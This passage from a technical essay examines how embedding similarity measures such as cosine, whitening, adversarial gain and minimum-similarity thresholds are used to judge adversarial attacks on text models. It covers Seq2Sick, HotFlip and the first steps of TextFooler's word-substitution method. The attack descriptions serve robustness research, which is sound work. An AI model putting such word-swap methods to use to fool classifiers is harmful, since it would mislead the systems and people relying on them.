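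To allow for related words, the formula can be written as (n − 1 + r)/n, where r is the cosine between the old word and the new one. A close synonym with r = 0.8 and an unrelated word with r = 0 then differ by 0.04 in a 20-word text and by 0.004 in a 200-word text. A measure meant to accept the synonym and reject the unrelated word has to distinguish scores this close together. Antonyms are even harder to reject, because words such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and GloVe may well give them a high r.

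As a text gets longer, the angular distance produced by a single word swap shrinks more slowly than the cosine distance. When the text grows from 20 words to 200, the cosine distance falls by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005, but the angular distance falls only by a factor of about three, from 0.101 to 0.032.

Real encoders break every one of these assumptions, with effects in both directions. Word vectors within a sentence are far from perpendicular. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, computed the cosine between every pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of 1,000 English sentences. The tokens were close together in BERT and closer still in three later models of the same family. If any two different words have a cosine of c, the cosine distance after one swap becomes

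1 − cos(s, s′) = (1 − c) / (n(1 + (n − 1)c))

Suppose a sentence embedding is the average of equal-length word vectors, and the vectors of any two different words have cosine c. Swapping one word in a 20-word sentence then leaves a cosine of 0.95 between the two sentences if c = 0, but 0.998 if c = 0.5. The similarity is higher because averaging preserves the component that all the word vectors share and largely cancels the components that distinguish them.

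| Words in the original | One word swapped, c = 0 | One word inserted, c = 0 | One word swapped, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.935 | 0.982 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |

In a transformer, however, changing one word changes the vectors of all the others, so a "not" can move the embedding by much more than its share of the text. Some encoders also don't take a plain average. InferSent keeps the maximum in each dimension, and SimCSE uses the vector of one special token. Training on contradictions can teach an encoder to give a decisive word more weight. The formula (n − 1)/n is therefore best treated as an estimate for an encoder that has learned nothing about which words matter.

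Even r does not depend only on meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses that had the same meaning. Cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, two uses of a word with the same meaning would score about 0.1 lower if the word were a thousand times as common.

### Crowded embeddings

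If embeddings pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine between unrelated texts would be 0. Researchers call such a space isotropic. In an anisotropic space, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences in three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which does not use context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to almost 1 in the last. A raw cosine can therefore be misleading. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random average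 from each score before interpreting it.

The same thing happens with whole sentences. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine between random sentence pairs for 19 encoders, six of which are in the table. The last column gives the share of the total variance in the most variable dimension.

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Average cosine, random pairs | Variance in top dimension |
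|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

A cosine of 0.7 is typical of unrelated sentences under E5-large but indicates a close relation under all-mpnet-base. A minimum similarity chosen for one encoder can therefore be almost meaningless for another, even if both rank sentence pairs well.

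InferSent was not among the 19, but its design probably causes crowding as well, because each entry in its sentence vector is the maximum of the words' values in that dimension. If those values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the maximum over ten words would be positive in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Real values are not independent, but taking the maximum still pushes entries upwards, and two vectors with only positive entries always have a positive cosine.

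The last two columns of the table describe different problems. The first is a component that all vectors share. Let a = (1, 0, 3) and b = (0, 1, 3), and suppose that only the first two coordinates carry meaning. The cosine of a and b is 0 in those two coordinates but 9/10 in all three. If every vector has 3 as its third coordinate and all are equally long in the other two, the shared component only narrows the range of scores. The order of the pairs does not change, and subtracting the shared component restores the original cosines.

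The problem is worse if the dominant coordinate varies from text to text. The vector c = (1, 0, 0.5) matches a exactly in the coordinates that carry meaning, but its cosine with a is only 0.71. So b, which shares only the large third coordinate with a, ranks as more similar to a than c does, and no choice of threshold can correct that ordering.

Parupudi's results fit this distinction. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other formulas on seven datasets of rated or labelled sentence pairs, and classed an encoder as crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the variance. On the ten well-spread encoders, which include E5-large despite its high cosines for random pairs, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in Spearman correlation. On the nine crowded ones, where cosine's correlation was 0.324, the best alternative beat it by 0.055. The winning formulas compare the rank order of the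 coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one huge coordinate influences them less than it does cosine.

The share of variance in the top dimension predicted the gain from switching formulas with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The correlation was only 0.69 for the average cosine between random pairs. An encoder's training is a useful but unreliable guide to how crowded its embeddings are. E5-Mistral's are crowded despite contrastive training, while those of a multilingual version of BERT are well spread without it.

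Parupudi also tested the cause by removing the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other formulas shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, presumably because those directions carried information about meaning. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause cosine's disadvantage on the crowded encoders, although removing them also removes any other information they carry.

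Cosine can be the best simple formula for an encoder and still not be good enough for a given purpose. One of the seven datasets, PAWS, consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, often in a different order, each labeled as a paraphrase or not. On the well-spread encoders, the correlation between cosine and these labels averaged 0.236, compared with 0.593 on a dataset from the question site Quora with the same kind of labels. No other formula did noticeably better on PAWS. Most of the texts in the study were short, so it does not establish how cosine behaves on long documents.

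### Spreading the vectors out

One remedy is to correct the embeddings after training. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, argue that the formula for the cosine presupposes perpendicular axes with equal scales, and that crowding is a sign that BERT's embeddings do not meet this condition. The argument is heuristic, but the correction is simple. It first subtracts the average embedding μ of some collection of sentences. It then finds the perpendicular directions along which the collection varies independently, and divides each embedding's component in each direction by the standard deviation there. As a formula,

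x̃ = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

where the columns of U are the directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances. Afterwards the collection has an average of zero and the same variance in every direction.

With an average of BERT's first and last layers as the embedding, whitening raised the Spearman correlation on the STS benchmark from 0.590 to 0.682 when the collection came from NLI data, and to 0.713 when it came from the benchmark's own sentences. On SICK-R, the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.636 with NLI data and to 0.606 with SICK-R's own sentences. After whitening, the cosine of a pair depends on which other sentences were in the collection, so anyone who reports a whitened score should also report the collection.

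Whitening is still used. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it to embeddings when choosing training examples for language models.

The other main remedy is contrastive training, which spreads the vectors out as the encoder learns. Gao and colleagues describe its effect using two quantities. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of matching pairs, and uniformity measures how evenly all the embeddings cover the sphere of possible directions. The part of the loss that pushes unrelated sentences apart also reduces an upper bound on the variation along the strongest direction, which makes variation more even across directions. The part that pulls matching sentences together preserves alignment. Whitening doesn't pull matching sentences together, and Gao and colleagues found that it improved uniformity but worsened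 alignment.

The difference shows up in the correlations with human ratings. Across seven STS datasets, Gao and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.567 for plain BERT, 0.663 for BERT after whitening, and 0.763 for a version of SimCSE that needs no labelled data. In this version, the matching pairs are two encodings of the same sentence, which differ only because the network randomly switches off some of its units each time.

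Spreading embeddings out more is not always better. *CSE-SFP* (2025), which introduces another contrastive method, notes that alignment and uniformity compete. An encoder could score best on alignment by giving every sentence the same vector, but this would ruin uniformity.

### When a cosine has no fixed value

Crowding distorts cosines, though they are still well defined for a given trained model. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes linear recommendation models whose training goal does not determine the cosine between two learned vectors at all. These models give every user and every item, such as a film, a vector. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how interested the user is in that item. After training, people often use the cosine between two items' vectors to judge how similar the items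 are.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead gives −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer one cosine over the others.

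Whether training settles the matter depends on regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues write the model as X ≈ XABᵀ, where X is the table of users and items, the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. They compare two common penalties:

penalty on the product: λ‖ABᵀ‖²

penalty on each factor: λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

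Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rescaling replaces A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix with one scaling factor per dimension. D and D⁻¹ cancel in the product, so the first penalty does not change and every D is equally good. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. The second penalty changes with D and leaves a single solution apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines.

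Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable choices of D produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. The second penalty gave a unique pattern, but a unique cosine can still be a poor measure of similarity, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this pattern is the best one.

They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because such models combine several kinds of regularization in different layers. This is a conjecture, and how well it holds depends on the training method. Bouhsine replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training uses vectors of length 1, as contrastive losses based on the cosine do, because rescaling would change their lengths. Normalizing the vectors only after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their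 directions.

Bouhsine's proof also requires a collection with enough different vectors to rule out any rescaling that preserves their lengths but changes their cosines. Suppose the only two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. Multiplying their first coordinates by √0.5 and their second by √1.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes the cosine from 0 to −0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule this out because its length would change, and a large and varied collection will almost certainly contain enough vectors of that kind. Bouhsine's reply therefore holds in practice, and the objection of Steck and colleagues is of little concern for SimCSE and most current encoders.

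This argument applies more strongly to encoders trained through a classifier, such as the standard version of Sentence-BERT. BERT's last step multiplies each dimension by one learned constant and adds another, so training could triple both constants for one dimension and divide the matching classifier weights by three. This would change the cosines but leave every predicted label the same. InferSent's classifier could also compensate for rescaling, but an LSTM's outputs have a limited range, so there is less room to rescale them.

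In practice these cosines are clearly not arbitrary, since Sentence-BERT's agree fairly well with human ratings. Its training starts from BERT's existing scales and probably does not move them far. The NLI labels do not guarantee this agreement, which depends on a lucky starting point.

### Replacing the formula

Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine directly or standardizing the data beforehand. Others keep the embeddings and change the formula. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes a measure called recos, which divides the dot product by the largest value that reordering the entries of the two vectors could give. When the dot product is positive, that value is the dot product of the two vectors after each is sorted in ascending order. Cosine similarity reaches 1 only if one vector is a positive multiple of the other, but recos reaches 1 whenever their entries have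 the same order from smallest to largest. For (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4), the cosine is 0.98 and recos is 1.

Ai tested recos with 11 models on seven STS datasets. It beat cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations, tied in five and lost in one. The average Spearman correlation, multiplied by 100, rose from 65.83 to 66.12. The improvement is consistent but small, and the sorting makes recos slower to compute. Recos is also harder to interpret, because rotating all the embeddings together can change it, even though every cosine, and therefore any loss based on the cosine, stays the same. Since recos is never closer to zero than the cosine, keeping the same threshold would also let more altered texts through.

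Parupudi's earlier paper *Magnitude Matters* (2025) tries to recover the information in vector length with two formulas. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they are

overlap similarity = u · v / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − |u · v|)

hyperbolic tangent similarity = tanh(2 u · v / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²))

On paraphrase and inference data, overlap similarity and the hyperbolic tangent version both came closer to the correct labels than cosine did, by average squared error. With all-mpnet-base, overlap similarity reduced the error on the Quora pairs from 0.249 to 0.177, and the hyperbolic tangent version reduced it on PAWS from 0.511 to 0.335. On SICK, however, overlap similarity raised the error from 0.032 to 0.077. The Spearman correlations matched cosine's to four decimal places on all seven datasets.

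This is expected, because all-mpnet-base produces vectors of length 1, so their length carries no information. For such vectors with a positive cosine c, overlap similarity is c/(2 − c) and the other measure is tanh(c). Both rise with c, so they change the scores but not the ranking of pairs. Lower scores reduce the error on a dataset like PAWS, where many pairs have a high cosine but are not paraphrases.

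Parupudi's 2026 study reached much the same conclusion about both formulas. After it fitted a curve to convert each measure's scores into predicted labels, the typical difference in squared error between measures fell from 0.052 to 0.0025. On encoders with crowded embeddings, whose lengths can vary, the two formulas ranked pairs slightly worse than cosine did. For unit vectors, a minimum overlap similarity of 0.905 accepts the same texts as a minimum cosine of 0.95.

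## Dividing the change in output by the distance between inputs

A similarity constraint needs a cut-off, and no single cosine marks the point at which the meaning of every text changes. Henderson and colleagues avoid the cut-off by dividing by the distance between the two inputs. They define the adversarial gain of an altered text x′ as

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′)

where x is the original text, f is the target model, and D_out and D_in are distances between outputs and between inputs. Researchers can choose whichever distances suit the task, including distances between embeddings. A large change in output after a small change in input gives a high gain, while the same change in output after a heavy rewrite gives a low one.

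The idea comes from control theory, where engineers want to know how strongly a system such as an autopilot amplifies differences between its inputs. A system has an incremental gain of at most γ if, for any two input signals u₁ and u₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂,

‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ γ‖u₁ − u₂‖

The double bars stand for the size of a signal over its whole duration. For an ordinary function, the smallest valid γ is its Lipschitz constant. Both the smallest γ for signals and the Lipschitz constant are worst-case quantities, since a single pair of inputs can raise them if the output changes enough relative to the distance between the inputs. Henderson and colleagues also describe an upper bound over all inputs, but they report averages in their experiments.

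Gain does not require an oracle because it only compares the model's outputs with each other. An attack success rate assumes that the right answer stays the same, while gain assumes only that outputs should change roughly in proportion to inputs. The attacker can therefore alter the text as much as they like, since a bigger alteration also raises the denominator. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an attack from *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) that aimed to make a translation model include "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") in its German output. The attack succeeded by changing the toddler in the source sentence to a dog and "cooking" to "sit". The model made no mistake, because it translated the altered sentence correctly.

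### What counts as a high gain

A gain alone does not show that the model was wrong, so Henderson and colleagues estimate what is normal. They draw two batches of unaltered texts with no text in common, pair texts across the batches and compute the gain for each pair. They then put a confidence interval around the average using the bootstrap, which resamples the measured values thousands of times. If an altered text has a gain above this "real" average, they consider a mistake more likely. They also suggest measuring the gain of human readers, which would show how much change in an answer is reasonable.

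Comparing the ratio for an attacked text and its original with the ratio for random pairs assumes that a ratio typical of distant texts is also right for close ones. Two texts picked at random are usually about different things, so the distance between them is large and their ratio is small, whereas an attacked text is almost the same as its original. The assumption is false for a classifier, because its output has to change somewhere, and two texts on either side of that boundary can be very close.

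*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "this was a good movie", where replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label. If the output distance is 1 for a changed label and the input distance is the number of changed words, a correct classifier has a gain of 1 on this pair. The average gain for real pairs in the sentiment experiment by Henderson and colleagues was 0.018, so the correct answer here has more than 50 times that average.

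### The summarization experiment

Henderson and colleagues first tested gain on a model that turns news sentences from the GigaWord collection into headlines. They embedded the sentences and headlines with InferSent, the encoder trained on inference labels, and measured both distances as one minus the absolute cosine.

The attack, Seq2Sick, searches for changes to the word vectors of the input that push every word of the original headline out of its position. A penalty keeps the number of changed words low, and each altered vector has to match a real word. On 1,000 GigaWord sentences averaging 30 words, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time and changed 2.17 words on average. Cheng and colleagues checked whether meaning survived by running a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences from another news dataset, where only 2.2% of the alterations changed the sentiment. This check is weak because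 an alteration can change the meaning without changing the sentiment, as when one of theirs turned "asia 's leaders" into "lynn 's leaders".

The mean gain was 134.62 for attacked texts, with an interval from 102.31 to 163.05, and 2.174 for real pairs, with an interval from 2.14 to 2.20. Henderson and colleagues print three examples:

| Change to the input | Input distance | Output distance | Gain |
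|---|---|---|---|
| "games" becomes "periods" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| "hamas-led" becomes "gaza-israel" | 0.00 | 0.46 | 4,693.82 |
| Seven words become "beef" | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.59 |

The second example changes "hamas-led" to "gaza-israel" in a sentence about the Palestinian prime minister's government, and the headline changes from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue". The gain is high because InferSent placed the two inputs at distance zero. Henderson and colleagues attribute the high gain to the change in meaning, but the output distance is smaller than in the other two examples. They add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain is the output distance, about 0.469, divided by 0.0001. With a constant of 0.001 it would have been 469, and with 0.00001 it would have been 46,938.

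A single case like this can dominate an average. Suppose that 99 of 100 attacked texts have a gain of 2.174, the real average, and the last has a gain of 4,693.82. The mean is then 49.1, more than 22 times the real average, while the median is still 2.174. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 28 such cases would contribute 131 to the mean, nearly all of the reported 134.62. Henderson and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were, so the mean cannot show how the attack affected a typical text.

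### Why the distance may have been zero

InferSent's code may explain this. The copy in TextAttack, a software library for attacks on text, carries Facebook's 2017 copyright notice and deletes every word it has not loaded a vector for before encoding a sentence. If it had no vector for either "hamas-led" or "gaza-israel", it would have encoded the same remaining words both times, and the distance would be exactly zero.

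This is an inference, since Henderson and colleagues do not discuss missing words, but their numbers support it. A gain of 4,693.82 with an output distance below 0.47 means the input distance was under 0.0000002. An encoder that had processed two different words would be very unlikely to produce embeddings that close. The inference also fits one of their sentiment examples, in which the attack added "fiorentino brio" to the end of a review and the InferSent distance was again 0.0.

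A word can lack a vector even if the published table contains it. One loading function in the code keeps only words that occur in the sentences it receives, so if it receives only the original texts, any new word that an attack introduces will have no vector. Another function loads a fixed number of vectors from the top of the table. TextAttack uses this function for its own InferSent constraint and loads 100,000 words. With either function, an attacker can swap one word that has no vector for another without increasing the distance.

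### The sentiment experiment

The other experiment used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a small convolutional network as the target model. The attack was the word-level version of HotFlip, which uses the gradient of the model's loss to estimate which word replacement would increase the loss most. This requires only one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the model on every candidate.

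Ebrahimi and colleagues had tried to protect the meaning by allowing a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and had a cosine above 0.8 between their word vectors. They also excluded very common words such as "the". Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. Henderson and colleagues dropped the cosine rule because it left them with attacks on only 95 sentences. Without it they got an altered version of every sentence, though many did not fool the model. In principle, they could drop the rule because gain is supposed to discount replacements that change the meaning.

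The input distance is either computed with InferSent or is the number of words that differ. The change in output is either a step function, which is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's label probabilities for the two inputs and ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

| Input distance | Output distance | Gain, real pairs | Gain, attacked texts | Attacked divided by real |
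|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Jensen–Shannon | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | 13.75 (−1.93 to 25.32) | 16 |
| InferSent | Step | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) | 22.6 (−3.96 to 42.5) | 19 |
| Words changed | Step | 0.018 (0.016 to 0.019) | 0.241 (0.227 to 0.255) | 13 |
| Words changed | Jensen–Shannon | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.008) | 0.121 (0.115 to 0.127) | 15 |

A plain count of changed words separates attacked texts from real pairs about as well as InferSent does, with far tighter intervals. The count contains no information about meaning, so a wide gap between the two columns doesn't show that a distance tracks meaning. Most of the gap is probably there because attacked texts are close to their originals, while real texts are far from each other. With the step function, the count also adds little to the usual success rate. If every attack had changed exactly one word, the mean gain of 0.241 would be a success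 rate of 24.1%.

Two of the InferSent intervals extend below zero, although a ratio of two nonnegative distances cannot be negative. The simplest bootstrap interval, which takes percentiles of the resampled means, could not have gone below zero. A common alternative mirrors those percentiles around the estimate, and it can go below zero when a few huge values skew the data. If Henderson and colleagues used it, undoing the mirroring gives intervals of 2.2 to 29.4 for the first row and 2.7 to 49.2 for the second. The low ends would then come from resamples with few or none of the huge values.

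Zero distances would produce this pattern. With the step function, a changed label at distance zero has a gain of 1/0.0001, or 10,000, so two such cases in every thousand would add 20 to the mean. They would add 12 with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.60, as in the "fiorentino brio" example. That would leave only 2.6 and 1.75 for the other texts, about twice the real averages instead of 16 or 19 times. Counting words avoids the problem because two different texts always differ by at least one word.

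The step function also makes the real average almost useless as a warning threshold. With InferSent, any changed label gives a gain above 1.18 unless the input distance is greater than 0.85 (a cosine below 0.15).

### Where the ratio helps and where it misleads

The best argument for gain is that a change in output should count less against the model when the input's meaning has changed a lot. A success rate ignores this, as two of the sentiment examples show. In one, the attack added "cram cheesy" to a sentence ranking a film among an actor's best, and the model's probability for "positive" fell from 1.00 to 0.34. In the other, the attack replaced "dumb" with "ineffective" in a sentence calling a film as lively and fun as it is dumb, and the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.01.

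Both count as full successes for the attack, but "cheesy" is a real criticism, and some doubt about the label is reasonable. The InferSent distance was 0.22 for "cheesy" and 0.13 for "ineffective", and the gains were 1.34 and 4.94. The higher gain for "ineffective" seems right. Henderson and colleagues conclude that the model is less likely to be wrong in the "cheesy" case because its gain is close to that of real data. A gain of 1.34 is well above the real average of 0.85 and outside its interval, but that interval only describes the uncertainty of the average, and individual real pairs may often have a gain of 1.34. A fair test would compare the example with the spread of individual gains, which Henderson and colleagues do not report.

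Dividing by the distance excuses a large change in output only if the distance reflects how much the input changed. Replacing seven of a sentence's 19 words and punctuation marks with "beef" leaves nonsense, yet the InferSent distance was only 0.15. The resulting gain of 3.59 is above the real average, so it penalizes the summarizer for failing to summarize gibberish consistently.

Long texts make this worse, because replacing one word moves the embedding less. If the embedding is a plain average of perpendicular word vectors, a changed label has a gain of 20 in a 20-word review and 200 in a 200-word one. The higher gain makes sense if the word was trivial, since a trivial word should matter even less in a longer text. But if the swap was "approved" for "rejected", the model was right to change the label in both reviews, and it still gets a worse score for the longer one.

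Cosine distance also exaggerates the ratio, because for small angles a ratio of cosine distances is roughly the square of the ratio of angles. In the "games" example, the inputs are 18 degrees apart and the outputs are 60 degrees apart, so the ratio is 3.3 with angles and 9.5 with cosine distances. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, so gain lacks a useful property of the control-theory version, in which a limit on the effect of each small step also limits the effect of many steps in a row.

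Even with a perfect distance, gain without an oracle would not measure whether a change made the output better or worse. In the "games" example, the input was about the leading scorers in the German football league. The attack changed the headline from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The second headline is arguably the better summary, but the gain is more than four times the real average. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a gain of zero, so gain also does not detect the overly stable models that Jia and Liang worried about.

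### Adding instead of dividing

Michel and colleagues weigh the same two changes against each other without dividing by the input distance. Their criterion is for models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems, and it uses a reference translation y written by a person. With s as a similarity score from 0 to 1, the damage to the output is

d = (s(y, f(x)) − s(y, f(x′))) / s(y, f(x))

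or 0 if the new output is at least as close to the reference as the old one. The success of the attack is then

success = s(x, x′) + d

An attack succeeds if this sum is above 1, meaning it has damaged the output more than it has changed the input. If the input distance is 1 − s(x, x′), this is equivalent to d divided by the input distance being above 1. The same attacks therefore succeed under a sum and a ratio if both use the same distances and a threshold of 1.

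The sum and the gain differ in how they treat cases beyond the line. The sum can never exceed 2, so one odd case cannot dominate an average. In the three summarization examples, using InferSent distances and replacing d with the output distance, the sum is 1.45, 1.46 and 1.40, whereas the gains range from 3.59 to 4,693.82. The sum also would not penalize a better headline, because d is 0 when the output improves.

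However, Michel and colleagues have to assume that the reference is still correct for the altered text, an assumption that gain does not require. A trivial attack can also pass easily when the two parts are summed. If an edit leaves the input similarity at 0.99 and lowers the output score by 2%, the sum is 1.01, which is above the threshold of 1. For classification, they suggest counting a changed label as a full loss, but every changed label then gives a sum of at least 1, and they note that the threshold needs adapting. They recommend reporting the two parts separately and using the sum only when a single number is needed.

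They measured similarity with chrF, the overlap of character runs, not with embeddings. In one attack, swapping letters in three French words left a chrF of 0.81 and damaged the translation by 84%, so similarity and damage added up to 1.65. In another, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" and the translation got no worse. The sum was only 0.54 because the two typos had halved the chrF of a short sentence, though any French reader would still understand it.

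Michel and colleagues then compared three attacks, each changing three words, on two kinds of network with two ways of splitting words and three source languages.

| Attack | Average success over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|
| Any replacement word | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the model's own embedding space | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Swapped letters inside the word | 1.03 to 1.10 |

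Only letter swaps scored above 1 throughout. Choosing nearby words in the embedding space preserved the meaning less well than one might expect, and once replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). But chrF is biased toward letter swaps, since they keep most characters in place. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that METEOR, a measure that counts synonyms as matches, gave the nearby words higher scores for Czech and German. The criterion is also least reliable for letter swaps, the only attack that consistently passes it, because chrF's correlation with human ratings was weakest there, at 0.38 compared with about 0.6 for the other two attacks.

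Their training experiment gives a practical reason to preserve meaning. They trained a Czech–English model only on altered inputs, paired with the original translations. With unrestricted replacements, its chrF on normal text fell from 44.2 to 41.4, presumably because many of the translations no longer matched their inputs. With letter swaps, it fell only to 43.7, and the damage from letter-swap attacks dropped from 24% to 16%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists later work based on the criterion, including an adaptation to semantic parsing and an attack trained with the scores as rewards.

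### Later ratios

Later ratio measures mostly start from the Lipschitz constant. The closest relative of gain is a measure by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. They study explanations that give each word a score for its contribution to the label. An attack tries to change these scores while the label stays the same, and its strength is

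k(s) = max d(A(s′), A(s)) / d(s′, s)

where A(s) is the explanation for text s and the maximum is over texts s′ close to s. They average k over a dataset. For the denominator they use half the cosine distance between embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder or a newer encoder, MiniLM, and as an alternative the relative increase in how surprising a language model finds the text.

Their reason for dividing is the same as that of Henderson and colleagues, and their examples illustrate it well. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" gave a ratio of 30, while changing it to "newspaper the delete key" gave 1.1. However, the ratio is sensitive to small changes in similarity. The reported similarity for "hit" was 0.98, which could be rounded from any value between 0.975 and 0.985, so the ratio could be anywhere between 21 and 35. Tiny denominators are a greater danger when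 taking the maximum than when taking a mean. Ivankay and colleagues' attack partly avoids this because it picks each replacement only by its effect on the explanation and doesn't search for small distances. *DARE* (2023) applies the same ratio to medical texts, using embeddings trained on that field instead of general encoders.

Some ratios can be computed without an attack. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind Seq2Sick) compares each text with its neighbours in the dataset. For each pair, it divides the distance between the embeddings in a language model's last layer by the distance in its first layer to get a ratio γ. A text's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. A pair contributes 8.125 if its distance either doubles or halves, and 2 if its distance stays the same. The score therefore also detects a model that merges inputs it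 should keep apart, which gain misses. It does not show whether a given pair should have moved apart or together.

Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, invert the ratio and use it as a measure of similarity. They compare two texts of equal length position by position, before and after a language model has taken context into account, and divide the largest distance before by the largest distance after. They reason that context should reduce the difference made by a synonym but amplify the difference made by a word that doesn't fit. They replaced one to three words with either synonyms or random words in 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and a book about hackers.

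When one word was replaced, the cosine between averaged embeddings was nearly the same for synonyms and random words, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94. For the new ratio, the correlation was 0.47, and synonyms clearly scored higher overall. But the random words often broke the grammar, as in "treasure than relations" for "treasure good relations", so the test may partly measure whether a sentence is well formed. It included no negations or antonyms, which fit their context well.

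Other work divides by edit distance instead of embedding distance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's local sensitivity as the largest shift in its output after the smallest possible edit, so the denominator is 1 and a near-zero distance cannot inflate the ratio. Edit distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a principled basis for applying Lipschitz constants to language models.

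*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this to prove guarantees for text classifiers. The method limits how much each layer of the network can amplify an edit. A single run of the model then gives a number of character edits that provably cannot change its answer, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. The proof is sound, but it doesn't account for meaning. A classifier with a guarantee of four edits on the polar bear sentence would give the same answer after someone inserted "not" and a space. On a task where the negation changes the right answer, the guarantee would certify a mistake, as the pixel guarantee did for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand.

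## Using a minimum similarity to decide which attacks count

Most papers on attacks against text classifiers use a cut-off instead of a ratio. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an adversarial example:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here X is the original text, X′ is the altered text, F is the target model and ε is the minimum similarity. The second requirement, that the similarity between X and X′ be at least ε, is a similarity constraint. The attack success rate counts only altered texts that meet both requirements, so it depends on the constraint as well as on the target model.

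### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, the attack built by Jin and colleagues, became a standard baseline, and later attacks reused much of its design. It needs only the target model's label probabilities. It starts by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability to that fall. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative, but only 0.3 when "contrived" is deleted. The word's importance is then 0.6 for the fall in "negative" plus 0.6 for the rise in "positive", or 1.2. TextFooler does not change very common words such as "the" and "when".

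It then goes through the remaining words, starting with the most important, and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors whose makers had pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. The cosine between the two words has to be above 0.7.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, encodes the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and drops the candidate if their similarity is too low.
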